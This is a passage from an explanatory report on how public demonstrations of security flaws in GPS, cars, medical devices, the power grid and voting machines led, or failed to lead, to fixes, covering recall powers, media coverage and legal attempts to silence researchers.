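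The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 required the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. An executive order in February 2020 directed agencies to help important industries prepare for GPS disruptions, but it didn't fund a backup. The land-based system still did not exist when a House subcommittee discussed the subject on 4 June 2026.

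Dyer told the subcommittee that a new backup might not be needed. Her association had counted at least 17 systems already in use that complement GPS, and she argued that land-based transmitters wouldn't help ships and aircraft far from the United States. Some of the association's members sell satellite alternatives, so they would benefit if the government bought those instead. But she also said the Department of Transportation and the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the ban on jamming equipment, lacked the money and staff to deal with interference.

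### When attackers began to spoof GPS

As late as 2016, Psiaki and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack with a spoofer like the one from 2008. Iran claimed to have captured a CIA drone by spoofing in 2011, but Humphreys's team considered the claim highly questionable. But attacks were becoming easier. In June 2015 somebody posted free GPS simulator software online, much as the 2008 paper had warned, and a researcher at the University of Bath confirmed that it could fool a standard receiver.

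In June 2017 a ship's captain near the Russian Black Sea port of Novorossiysk reported that GPS placed his vessel at an airport. Other ships nearby had similar trouble. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *The Growing Threat of Electronic Warfare in Civilian Airspace* (2025), Humphreys dates the start of such attacks to that year and says they have since become more sophisticated and widespread. They now affect airliners.

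Dyer cited a website's count of more than 55,000 reported interference events affecting commercial aviation in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024. The count is a rough guide to spoofing at best, because it also includes jamming, which drowns out GPS with noise, and doesn't show how many flights received a false position. Many of the events happened near war zones abroad.

Real spoofing attacks on ships and airliners have led to letters, hearings and more concern, but as of June 2026 the civil GPS signal still had no signature. If the drone and yacht tests had failed to bring about that fix only because officials thought spoofing was hypothetical, the real attacks should have done so. The obstacles therefore probably lie in who would have to act and pay.

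### Who would pay for the fix?

Dyer counts more than 850 suppliers in the American satellite navigation industry and more than six billion GPS devices in use worldwide. FCA US could send a USB drive to every affected Jeep owner, but no company or agency could do the equivalent for GPS. Spoofing exploits the published signal rather than one maker's mistake, so no maker had an obvious duty to recall anything.

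A receiver maker that added a defence would have had to charge more for it, and most customers would never have noticed the benefit. Some defences were cheap, such as a sensor that measures total radio power. It would have detected the White Sands attack, in which the false signals were at least ten times as strong as the real ones, but it would probably miss a spoofer that was only slightly stronger. Better defences needed a second antenna or a more expensive receiver. In 2016 Psiaki and Humphreys still knew of no civilian receiver on sale that could resist a state-of-the-art attack, though some makers have since added spoofing detection.

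Some users with a lot to lose did protect themselves. Humphreys told Congress that the New York Stock Exchange compared GPS time with its own atomic clocks and would notice a shift faster than 0.05 nanoseconds per second. A spoofer who stayed below that limit could move the exchange's clock by less than 5 microseconds a day. Trading firms with computers in the same building often took time directly from GPS, and a popular clock they used could miss a shift 2,000 times faster. The drone test probably didn't prompt the exchange's precautions, which were in place by the time of the hearing, but they show that an organisation could act on its own when it would bear the loss itself.

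### What the demonstrations did change

The clearest effect was on research. Psiaki and Humphreys write that satellite navigation specialists had published little about sophisticated spoofing until the 2008 device worked, and that interest has grown since. They built spoofers themselves, so they aren't neutral. The tests also produced defences. At White Sands a Cornell University team tried a single-antenna detector, which caught every attack it was used on. The yacht's captain is a listed co-author of a 2014 paper on a two-antenna method, which Bhatti and Humphreys thought especially promising for ships.

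The evidence for an effect on the armed forces is weaker. In UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, a Defense Department aviation policy analyst called the drone test a wake-up call. The test didn't directly threaten encrypted receivers, but Shepard and colleagues pointed out that a military drone might be at risk if it switched to civil signals when someone jammed the encrypted ones. Newer satellites give military users much stronger protection against jamming, but there's no public evidence that the Texas tests contributed to that improvement.

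## Does a demonstration need a regulator with recall power and a ready fix?

Nobody could order the makers of GPS receivers to repair them, and nobody had a full repair. With the Jeep, a regulator had that power and the maker had an update, and the recall came two days after the article. This contrast suggests the hypothesis that a public demonstration leads to quick repair of the units already in use when someone can compel the maker or operator to act and a tested remedy already exists. "Quick" here means that most units are safe within about a year. A remedy can be an update or a replacement, such as a paper ballot. The hypothesis is wrong if quick repairs happen when either condition is missing, or don't happen when both hold.

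### Does US vehicle law require a crash first?

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a car that meets every specific safety standard. Under the U.S. Code, a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", and safety means protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury and death. Neither definition requires a crash or an attack. The definition of a defect dates from 1966, so NHTSA could have used it in 2010, when the university researchers told the agency about GM's Impala.

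In a 1975 case against General Motors about wheels, judges held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, and that the government need not explain why they fail. In a 1977 case against the company about carburettors that caused engine fires, judges held that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries could be an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA applied these rulings to software in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin. The agency wrote that if engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet. It added that a maker's failure to provide secure updates could itself be a safety defect.

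In the draft it had published that April, NHTSA dealt directly with hacking and listed five factors it would weigh:

- how long ago someone discovered the flaw;
- how much expertise an attacker needs;
- how much the public knows about the system;
- how long an attacker has to exploit the flaw;
- how specialised the equipment is.

NHTSA wrote that it might require a recall for a flaw that gave remote access to steering or brakes, even without a confirmed attack, because hackers could be expected to try to exploit it. Under NHTSA's factors, publishing a working method makes a flaw more likely to count as a defect, since attackers then need less skill and the system's workings are no longer secret. Several of the factors would have applied to the Jeep's flaw, because FCA US had known about it for 18 months and an ordinary device on Sprint's network was enough to reach the car.

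NHTSA left this passage out of the final version, after commenters asked it to study software and cybersecurity further. It said cybersecurity was still within its authority, but neither version had legal force. A carmaker could argue that the danger comes from a criminal and not from the car's design. In its recall report, FCA US declined to call the Jeep's flaw a defect and estimated that 1 per cent of the vehicles had it. The company recalled them all anyway, so no court had to rule on whether NHTSA could have forced the recall.

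NHTSA can also require companies to disclose information. Under the U.S. Code, a maker's recall notice must describe the defect clearly and evaluate the risk, which FCA US's press release of 16 July 2015 had not done. That September, NHTSA sent the company questions and gave it less than seven weeks to answer. The company faced fines of up to $17.35 million if it didn't respond.

### How often does the FDA order a recall?

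The FDA has had the power to order device recalls since 1990. Under the U.S. Code, it must issue an order if it finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death. The order first requires the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA can require a recall only after the company has had a chance for a hearing.

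GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA had used this power four times, on a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. It had not done so since 1992, so the recall of Medtronic's insulin pumps and the update to Abbott's pacemakers were voluntary. Companies also carried out all 3,934 device recalls of fiscal years 2020 to 2024 voluntarily. They found the problem themselves in 3,788 cases and the FDA found it in 145. The FDA formally requested the one remaining recall.

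MedTech Dive says the FDA rarely orders recalls because the process is slow and has many steps. GAO notes that companies almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one, so the power may work as a threat. But a company that knows the FDA hasn't ordered a recall in more than thirty years might not take that threat very seriously.

The FDA would probably find it hard to order a recall over a hacking flaw. A court let NHTSA act on a tiny number of expected injuries, but the FDA must find a reasonable probability of serious harm. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a patient's implant, so the agency would have to estimate that probability without past cases.

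### What can the grid's regulators order?

FERC can approve security standards for the grid or send them back, but it can't write or amend them. It can tell NERC, the industry's own body, to draft one. McClelland (2009), then head of FERC's reliability office, described the process to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph McClelland*. Industry volunteers write the draft. At least 75 per cent of the ballot pool must then vote, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour, so the companies that a standard would bind help decide whether it passes. An urgent procedure could in theory produce a standard in 60 days, but McClelland doubted that NERC could manage this, and the process would reveal the flaw and the proposed solution to attackers.

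Utilities also decided which of their own assets were critical, and therefore which ones the standards protected. In a survey that NERC began in December 2008, only 31 per cent of the companies that replied had identified even one critical asset. Among owners and operators of generators, which an Aurora attack would damage, the figure was 29 per cent. FERC's authority also excluded local distribution lines, and therefore nearly all of the grid in some large cities, including New York.

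Even collecting information from utilities was slow. Kelliher (2008), in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security*, told Congress that FERC had needed clearance from the White House budget office before it could propose making utilities report on Aurora.

Kelliher wanted Congress to let FERC impose temporary standards once a security agency had found a threat. A draft bill, discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2009–2010 Congress, would have let FERC issue rules against any weakness in a device's design or operation that exposed critical parts of the grid to attack. The bill would probably have covered Aurora. McClelland (2012) was still telling Congress that the existing procedures were too slow for urgent threats.

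Congress acted in December 2015, but it gave the new power to the Secretary of Energy. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can order emergency measures after the President declares a grid security emergency in writing. This covers attacks and solar storms that are happening or imminent and would do significant harm. Each order lapses after 15 days unless the President renews the declaration. The law also lets utilities recover their costs and protects sensitive information from release. Companies had worried about both issues after Aurora. The Department of Energy (2018) published its procedures in January 2018, about 19 months after the legal deadline.

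If engineers staged the Aurora test today, this power probably wouldn't apply, because the definition of an emergency doesn't cover a flaw shown in a laboratory with no sign of an attacker. Fifteen days would also be a short time for utilities to fit new relays at thousands of substations.

### Voting machines, websites and GPS

State officials approve voting systems and can withdraw that approval. Withdrawing it stops counties from using a machine but doesn't make the manufacturer repair it, so counties may have to pay for a replacement.

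In 2010, no US agency could order a website to fix a flaw for all its users, the way NHTSA could order a carmaker to recall defective cars. The Federal Trade Commission could take action against companies over poor security, but its case against Twitter didn't concern the flaw that Firesheep exploited.

NHTSA's recall power covers any part of a car as originally manufactured, so it would extend to a built-in GPS receiver. It doesn't cover the receiver on a yacht or the clock at a trading firm, and no agency is responsible for all three.

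### The cases compared

Times in the table run from the public demonstration unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Power to compel? | Remedy ready? | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Recall in two days; 68% of vehicles within about six months |
| Aurora, nuclear plants, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Three months from the regulator's letter, by the industry's account |
| Dutch voting machines, 2006 | Yes | Yes, paper | About 11 months until the government withdrew the approval rules |
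| California voting machines, 2007 | Yes | Yes, paper | Six months, in time for the next primary |
| Virginia voting machines, 2015 and 2017 | Yes | Yes, paper and scanners | About two months from each ban |
| Georgia voting machines, 2022 | Yes | Yes, an update | Not installed statewide after more than four years |
| GM Impala, 2010 | Yes | No | Four and a half to five years from the private warning |
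| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2011 | Yes | No | Eight years until the recall |
| St. Jude pacemakers, 2016 | Yes | No | One year until an update was available |
| Firesheep, 2010 | No | Yes | Default encryption after 16 months at Twitter and 33 at Facebook |
| Aurora, other utilities, 2007 | No | Yes, but disputed | Unknown |
| GPS spoofing, 2012 | No | No | No signed civil signal after 14 years |

All the quick fixes are in rows with both regulatory power and a ready remedy. The two Aurora rows are the best comparison because they involve the same flaw and the same month of warning. The nuclear regulator licenses each plant and asked for progress reports by fixed dates. FERC had no comparable power over the other utilities, and their responses varied widely. However, the nuclear industry's success was self-reported, and the industry was much easier to organise.

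Georgia doesn't fit the hypothesis. Its secretary of state could have withdrawn approval, and an update existed, but he had approved the machines himself and legislators wouldn't fund the work. This suggests that a legal power does little if the person who holds it doesn't want to use it. Every row would fit if "ready" excluded updates nobody has paid for, but changing the definition after seeing the result could rescue almost any hypothesis.

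Firesheep fits the hypothesis only if we don't count optional settings as fixes. Facebook offered optional encryption after three months and Twitter after less than five, with no regulator to order it. Both companies could make most of the change on their own servers at modest cost, and Firesheep had embarrassed them by name. Utilities also had some cheap options, but the Aurora video didn't show that any particular utility was vulnerable.

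A smaller case from 2015 shows how much it matters who controls the system. Claims Journal reports that GM learned on 29 July that a researcher had hacked its OnStar phone app, and that the company had patched its server by the next morning. Later that day GM found another way for hackers to unlock and start the cars of iPhone users, and fixed that too. GM had no fix ready at first, but it could make one overnight because it controlled the server and the app. But this was less than a week after the Jeep recall, so GM had good reason to worry about NHTSA.

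### Where do ready fixes come from?

The Jeep's two days understate the repair time, because most of the engineering happened in the 18 months between the first private report of the flaw and the article.

A fix is often ready because researchers told the manufacturer about the flaw privately before the demonstration. The researchers who exposed flaws in St. Jude's pacemakers and Medtronic's insulin pumps had not warned the makers first, and neither company had a remedy ready, though both might have been slow even with a warning.

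A private warning doesn't guarantee a fix either, as GM's Impala and the Animas pump showed. A warning seems to help most when the product can be updated and the maker knows when the public will find out.

This weakens the hypothesis as an explanation. If researchers who warn a company and set a date are more likely to find a fix ready, then a quick recall is partly due to the months of private work rather than the regulator.

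### How much can twelve rows prove?

Twelve rows can't prove much. Five concern voting machines or GPS, where a remedy means something different from a software update, and the two Aurora rows share a single test. The cases are also famous, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to be generous about whether a remedy was "ready".

The table gives some reason to doubt that recall power is enough by itself. In all three cases where a regulator had that power but no fix was ready, owners waited at least a year. Twitter, which had a fix and no such regulator, encrypted everyone's traffic by default in 16 months. So a ready fix looks more important than recall power, although websites are much easier to repair than pacemakers or cars. Recall power probably matters most for products like the Jeep, where the maker has a fix but someone still has to install it in a million vehicles.

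## What do journalists and television add to a demonstration?

Researchers often want journalists at a demonstration because coverage can make a company answer for a flaw it would rather not discuss, even though journalists can't order a recall or write an update. CNN showed the Aurora generator shaking itself apart, Dutch television broadcast the attack on the Nedap voting machine, and a *Wired* reporter drove the hacked Jeep. But a widely covered story about hacked cars in 2013 led to no recall, because the carmakers could reply that the hackers had needed physical access to the cars. Producers also want dramatic pictures, and at least one television programme staged a demonstration so badly that it discredited a serious concern.

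### What each side gets

Journalists and television give researchers an audience far beyond specialists. In July 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who hacked the Jeep two years later, appeared in *Forbes* and on NBC's *Today* show. KALW's *With Smarter Cars, The Doors Are Open To Hacking Dangers* (2013) reported that their work had caught the attention of millions. A journalist also serves as an outside witness, who can describe pressing a brake pedal that does nothing. In return, the journalist gets an exclusive and striking footage. According to Time's *Where NBC Went Wrong*, television newsmagazines multiplied in the early 1990s because they cost less than drama or comedy, and they relied increasingly on graphic images to compete.

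Publication also sets a deadline. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of open-source software, cites an estimate that immediate disclosure makes companies release a fix 35 days sooner. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) cites research by Arora and colleagues that also found disclosure speeds up fixes. But these findings cover publication of any kind, so a researcher can get the benefit without a reporter. FCA US went to the regulator because of a planned conference talk, and it released its update before *Wired* published anything.

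A reporter's request for comment can also get a silent company to respond, as it did with Medtronic over Jay Radcliffe's insulin pump and with GM over the Impala that *60 Minutes* showed in disguise. Even after responding, Medtronic took another eight years to recall its pumps.

### The same reporter, two years apart

Andy Greenberg, who wrote the Jeep article, had driven hacked cars before. In 2013, when he worked for *Forbes*, he drove a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius while Miller and Valasek sat in the back, as Carsales' *Hacker safety risk for new cars* describes. The two researchers, who had a DARPA grant, ran a cable from a laptop to the diagnostic port and sent messages over the CAN bus, according to International Business Times' *Car Hacking White Paper Released By DARPA-Funded Researchers*.

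Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek could jerk the Prius's steering wheel at high speed, make the car accelerate or brake, and tighten its seat belts. In the Escape, they could turn the wheel or disable the brakes at low speed. Miller once forgot that the attack was still running, drove the Escape into his garage and crushed his lawnmower.

The researchers had tried to share their findings with Ford and Toyota before going public. Both companies said they took the work seriously but were confident in their cars. Malwarebytes' *More on Subverting Automotive Computing Systems* quotes their statements to *Today*. Ford called the attack "a highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" that posed no risk to customers. Toyota said an attacker would have to be inside the car, take apart some of the instrument panel and connect a cable, all of which would be obvious.

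The carmakers' reply that the attack required physical access to the car missed the point of the test. Miller and Valasek wanted to find out what an attacker could do after getting into a car's network, and university researchers had already got into one by phone call in 2011. Don Bailey, who had himself hacked cars over the mobile network, said he was very disappointed with the companies. But the footage helped the carmakers because it showed two men with laptops in the back seat.

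In 2015 Greenberg drove for the same two researchers, who this time reached the car over the mobile network from miles away. FCA US announced a recall three days after his article. The two cases also differed in other ways. FCA US had an update ready and was already in trouble with its regulator, and Congress was paying more attention by then. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a car security bill on the day the article appeared, so they must have drafted it earlier. But both stories were famous and involved the same reporter and researchers, so publicity alone can't explain the recall.

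### Should they have used a public highway?

Greenberg was driving about 70 miles an hour when the researchers cut the Jeep's transmission. In his account, quoted by GBH, the car slowed to a crawl on a long overpass with no shoulder while other drivers honked and a truck approached from behind. He had agreed to the test, but the people in the other vehicles had not. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Commandeer a Moving Jeep* notes that Greenberg knew he would be hacked but not how.

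*Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) collected reactions to the Jeep demonstration. One security researcher said the profession shouldn't condone such behaviour, and a viewer apparently called the police. Hackett thought the team could have used an empty parking lot or a test track. Robert Graham of Errata Security argued that the risk was small by any rational measure and the benefits very large.

Miller told Ars Technica that the test was completely safe. He compared it to an ordinary breakdown, because Greenberg could still steer and could have pulled onto the shoulder. But there was no shoulder at that point, and Greenberg told PBS News Hour that the researchers hadn't known this. When the interviewer asked whether the highway had been the smartest choice, Greenberg said, "In retrospect, maybe not." He still thought it was important to show how frightening such an attack could be.

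Miller's better argument was that a tamer test had already failed. *60 Minutes* had shown the same sort of attack on a closed course a few months earlier, and he said "people couldn't relate it to real life". But the programme had also hidden the car's brand, so we can't tell whether the setting or the secrecy was to blame. A test-track demonstration with a recognisable Jeep might have worked just as well.

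Joshua Corman told Ars Technica that the *Wired* video had also set back cooperation between carmakers and security researchers. He co-founded I Am The Cavalry, a grassroots group that lobbies carmakers to adopt better security practices. He said at least two carmakers had planned to announce cooperation with researchers at that August's DEF CON conference, but pulled back after their lawyers saw the video as a "reckless stunt". In the video, Miller and Valasek shout "You're doomed!" at Greenberg as they take over the car. Corman feared that the setback could be permanent.

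He didn't name the two companies, so outsiders can't check the story or find out whether the companies had other reasons. Any harm to the industry was probably temporary. Guidehouse Insights later listed GM and Fiat Chrysler among the carmakers with programmes for researchers to report flaws. Tesla's chief technology officer joined two researchers on stage at that same DEF CON while they presented flaws in one of its cars. Corman also saw a benefit. He told Tenable's *It's a Reality* that the Jeep video had made many people aware of the danger of remote attacks.

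### How NBC discredited a real concern

On 17 November 1992, NBC's *Dateline* reported on GM pickup trucks built between 1973 and 1987, which had fuel tanks outside the frame. Critics said the tanks could catch fire in a side collision. The segment showed a car hitting one of the trucks and a fire breaking out.

NBC's consultants had taped model-rocket engines to the trucks to start a fire if the crash didn't, and NBC didn't tell viewers. After a tip, GM hired detectives, who searched 22 junkyards for evidence. NBC had said that the fuel tank ruptured, but an X-ray showed that it hadn't. GM's general counsel, Harry Pearce, presented the findings at a press conference on 8 February 1993. General Motors (1993) is a video of about two hours of it. GM sued for defamation the same day. NBC defended its report, then apologised on air the next evening.

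NBC claimed that a hot filament in a broken headlamp had started the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NBC's Gaffe*. In the apology, quoted in The Holmes Report's *GM fights back against explosive media coverage*, the presenter Jane Pauley said that staff had known about the devices but didn't mention them because consultants said they hadn't caused the fire. This may be true, but viewers who had learned about the rockets from GM had little reason to trust NBC about the headlamp.

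NBC paid GM $2 million, and Daily Bruin (1995) reports that three producers and a correspondent lost their jobs. NBC may also have settled quickly for commercial reasons, since its owner, General Electric, was a big supplier to GM, and GM had sent its warning through General Electric's top management.

The programme didn't need the crash footage to make its case. *Time* counted 57 seconds of it after 14 minutes of balanced debate, and NBC's news president said the story would have been sound without it. Days before NBC's apology, a jury had ordered GM to pay $105.2 million over the death of a teenager whose truck exploded after a collision. The Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit* reported that NHTSA was also investigating whether to recall 4.7 million of the trucks. The apology didn't end the investigation or the lawsuits by victims' relatives, but it let GM shift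 attention from its fuel tanks to NBC's honesty.

### Which laptop did the 2006 video show being hacked?

In their Black Hat video, David Maynor and Jon Ellch took over an Apple MacBook through its wireless connection. Maynor said on camera that he was attacking an external Wi-Fi card, made by another company, that was plugged into the laptop. This mattered because every MacBook already had its own card and driver (the software that operates the card), so few owners would ever use an external one.

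The confusion came from what Maynor told a reporter. Brian Krebs, then at *The Washington Post*, wrote under the headline "Hijacking a Macbook in 60 Seconds or Less" that the laptop's own driver had the same flaw. He later added that Maynor had privately shown him the attack without the external card. Maynor's employer, SecureWorks, then said in a statement that the attack in the video had not exploited Apple's driver. Apple said that SecureWorks had given it no evidence of a flaw in its products.

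John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, thought Maynor and Ellch were probably frauds. In *The Curious Case of the Supposed MacBook Wi-Fi Hack* (2006), he asked why Krebs had neither checked whether Maynor had altered the laptop's software nor asked him to repeat the attack on a MacBook that Krebs supplied.

Apple then fixed serious flaws in its own wireless drivers that September. *AirPort Update 2006-001 and Security Update 2006-005* (2006) warned that a nearby attacker might be able to run programs on an unpatched computer. Apple credited an internal audit with finding the flaws. According to The Register's *Maynor reveals missing Apple flaw* (2007), Maynor showed emails early that year in which he had told Apple about flaws in its products, and said legal threats had kept him silent. In Dark Reading's *Apple Flap Redux*, he said he had used another company's card to avoid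 putting Apple users at risk.

That was a good reason to use the external card, but not to choose a MacBook. Krebs had reported that the pair chose one partly because Maynor thought Mac users were smug about security. They wanted the attention an attack on Apple would bring without demonstrating one.

Maynor's later evidence didn't settle the argument either. At the 2007 conference he made a MacBook crash, but he didn't take it over. Gruber (2007) accepted that the crash was real, but noted that Apple had already replaced that version of its system before the original video. If the attack didn't work on the newer version, it might have had nothing to do with the flaws Apple fixed in September 2006. Maynor didn't publish technical details until September 2007, 13 months after the video, according to eWeek's *Researcher Publishes Apple Wi-Fi Exploit Details*. He was probably right that Apple's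 drivers had dangerous flaws, but the video couldn't prove it.

### What must a staged showing disclose?

Every demonstration in this section was staged, but that alone didn't discredit any of them. *Wired*'s readers knew that Greenberg had agreed to the hack. Critics called the test reckless, but they didn't dispute that the attack worked.

| | *Dateline*, 1992 | MacBook, 2006 | Jeep, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
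| What had the presenters added? | Rocket engines, which they didn't mention | An external Wi-Fi card, which they mentioned | Nothing to the car beforehand; the attack changed its software remotely |
| Did the claims match the pictures? | No, the tank hadn't ruptured | No, Maynor told Krebs that Apple's own driver was vulnerable too | Mostly, though some reports said the researchers killed the engine on the highway |
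| When could outsiders check? | After GM found the evidence itself | 13 months later | About three weeks later |

Presenters should first disclose anything they added or changed, even if they think it made no difference. NBC's staff believed that the rockets hadn't started the fire, but they needed to let others test that belief. Presenters should also say plainly which product they attacked and what they haven't shown, such as a takeover when they have only caused a crash.

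The method is harder to check, because coordinated disclosure often requires researchers to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Gruber's suggestion helps with this problem. A reporter, or preferably an independent specialist, can buy the product, watch the attack on it and confirm the result without publishing how it works. Krebs's private viewing did not meet this standard because Maynor supplied the laptop.

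### Did *Homeland* and Dick Cheney help?

In a 2012 episode of the television thriller *Homeland*, a terrorist kills the US vice president by hacking his pacemaker. The hacker Barnaby Jack thought the episode was fairly realistic except for the distance of the attack. In a post for IOActive, he traced the idea to a *New York Times* article about the 2008 defibrillator experiment, which the show's creators said in an interview they had read. The episode showed a version of the experiment's result to millions of people who would never read the paper.

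Dick Cheney, vice president until 2009, had a similar worry about his defibrillator. He revealed in October 2013 that his doctors had disabled its wireless function when they replaced the device in 2007. Advisory Board's *Dick Cheney opens up about his heart* (2013) reports that his cardiologist, Jonathan Reiner, feared someone in the next hotel room or in a crowd might use the wireless function to kill him. Medtronic agreed to make a special version of the device for him. CBS News notes that this was years before Cheney saw *Homeland*, which he found credible.

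The published experiment can't have prompted Reiner's precaution either. University of Washington's *CNN* (2013) says that Tadayoshi Kohno and his colleagues began the research in 2006, but they didn't publish it until 2008. Cheney's story shows that one doctor took the threat seriously for an unusually likely target, but it isn't evidence that anyone tried to attack Cheney or that ordinary patients faced much risk. Cheney and Reiner were also promoting a book they had written together.

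There's little sign that either story changed the rules. GAO began its audit before the episode, and the FDA published its draft advice four months before Cheney's interview. The publicity might have helped the FDA finish the final version in 2014, but after the researchers' demonstrations, FDA officials had already promised to consider such attacks. In *Pacemakers Get Hacked On TV, But Could It Happen In Real Life?* (Hernez and Appleby, 2014), security scientist Ken Hoyme credited the FDA's advice with getting device makers to stop asking whether the threat was real and start asking what they had to do to satisfy the agency.

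Cheney's remedy of turning off the wireless link wouldn't suit most patients, because the link lets a bedside monitor send readings to the doctor. Without it, patients have to visit the clinic more often.

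## When have companies and courts stopped researchers from showing a flaw?

In five well-known disputes between 2001 and 2013, companies or public bodies used the law to try to stop researchers from publishing. Only one court order, in England, kept a paper's technical content unpublished for long. But a threatening letter could also keep researchers quiet, even if nobody sued. David Maynor blamed legal threats for his silence about Apple's wireless flaws.

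### The legal tools

A company that wants to keep a flaw quiet can usually choose among several kinds of law:

- **Anti-circumvention law** forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, or offering tools for doing so. The main US example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The software in a car or a pacemaker is copyrighted too, so the law can affect research that has nothing to do with piracy.
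- **Computer misuse law** forbids access to a computer without permission. Lawfare argues that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act often fail to distinguish criminals from researchers acting in good faith.
- **Trade secret law**, which English courts treat as part of the law of confidence, protects valuable information that its owner has kept secret.
- **Contracts**, including the terms people accept by clicking "I agree", may forbid users to take a product apart or publish what they find.

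A company can ask a court for an **injunction**, an order to do or not do something. A judge can grant a temporary one within hours, long before a trial. If a conference is days away, even a short-lived order can prevent the talk.

### Felten and the music industry, 2001

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 180 companies and organisations, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting digital music. Four were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording. Anyone who succeeded could claim up to $10,000 by signing over the rights to the work and keeping it confidential. Edward Felten of Princeton, Dan Wallach of Rice and seven colleagues broke all four watermarks and turned down the money. Felten and Wallach later examined Diebold's voting machines.

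A workshop accepted their paper for presentation on 26 April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten, copying Princeton's lawyer and the workshop's programme chair. He said that publishing the results would break the challenge's online agreement and could expose the team to action under the DMCA (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*).

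*First Amended Felten Complaint* (Felten, Liu and colleagues, 2001) describes the next two weeks. Verance, which made one of the watermarks, asked for 25 changes to the paper, more than half of them about technologies that were apparently not its own. The programme chair demanded a written agreement between the parties. His committee overruled him two days before the talk, but the team withdrew the paper because it feared a lawsuit. One team member, Min Wu, also removed a chapter from the online copy of her dissertation, although nobody had complained about it.

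The RIAA then said it had never intended to sue. The researchers didn't trust this and asked a court in June to declare that they could publish. Computable (2001) reported that they presented the paper that August, less than four months late. In November Judge Garrett Brown of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case. *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) shows that he found no real dispute, because the industry had repeatedly promised not to sue and the papers were already out. Without an immediate threat, the researchers' feeling of being silenced was not enough for the case to continue.

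The ruling left open whether the DMCA forbids an academic paper that explains how to break a lock, so the next researcher to receive such a letter would be no better able to judge the risk. SDMI went dormant in 2001 without adopting any of the technologies it had tested in the challenge.

### Cisco and Michael Lynn, 2005

At the Black Hat conference in July 2005, Michael Lynn planned to show how an attacker could run programs on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco and Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems, decided to cancel the talk, and Cisco had his slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and spoke anyway on 27 July.

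The two companies sued him that day. They accused him of infringing Cisco's copyright and revealing trade secrets, because he had reverse-engineered its software. Lynn settled the next day and accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the work further. By then an audience had heard the talk, and copies of the slides soon spread online.

Cisco had released corrected software in April without telling customers that it fixed a serious security flaw. Two days after the talk, it published an advisory explaining why they needed the update. The talk didn't cause the repair, but it probably led Cisco to publish the advisory.

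### The Boston transit authority and three students, 2008

Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were due to speak at the DEF CON hacking conference on 10 August 2008 about weaknesses in Boston's transit tickets and cards. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to its *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, the MBTA wanted them to stay silent until its suppliers had had time to fix the flaws. It also asked the court to stop them from saying in public that the system was insecure.

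Judge Douglas Woodlock granted a narrower order the day before the talk. The *Temporary Restraining Order* (Woodlock, 2008) barred the students from giving out any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system. Its wording closely follows the statute's ban on transmitting harmful code to a computer. The students asked the court to reconsider, and *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's Motion to Modify Terms* (Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa, 2008) described their work as academic research that applied known theories to the MBTA's system.

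Ten days after the first order, a second judge, George O'Toole, refused to extend it. *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (adamg, 2008) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented the students, as saying the court thought the MBTA unlikely to win under the computer misuse law. O'Toole read the ban on transmitting code as covering what someone sends to a computer, not what a speaker tells an audience.

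The students won in court, but too late to speak at their conference. The order hadn't kept their findings secret either, because the MBTA itself had put their documents into the public court record. The order's ten days were far too short for a repair, and the fare cards stayed vulnerable for years. At DEF CON in 2023, four teenagers explained how they had added money to the cards.

### NXP and Radboud University, 2008

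Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke the security of the Mifare Classic, a chip used worldwide in building passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card. Its maker, NXP, asked a court in Arnhem to block publication of their article. NXP said that even someone who knew the chip's secret algorithm would need considerable expertise to attack the chip. But if the attack software and equipment became public, it argued, "the hurdle for attacks would become low", according to Out-Law.

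On 18 July 2008, the court refused to block the article. It held that a judge may limit free speech only if there is an "urgent and obvious threat to society", according to UVA SRG's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008). It also said that the damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article, as Silicon Semiconductor reported. The team published in October as planned.

NXP objected that it hadn't had time to take extra security measures, and that some customers would need more than a few months to change their systems. It had a point about existing cards. Mondaq's *Oystercard maker fails in legal attempt to prevent students publishing details* says NXP brought out a new chip with a secure algorithm, but too late for the millions of cards already in use. An injunction of a few months wouldn't have been long enough to replace them.

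### Volkswagen and the car immobiliser, 2013–2015

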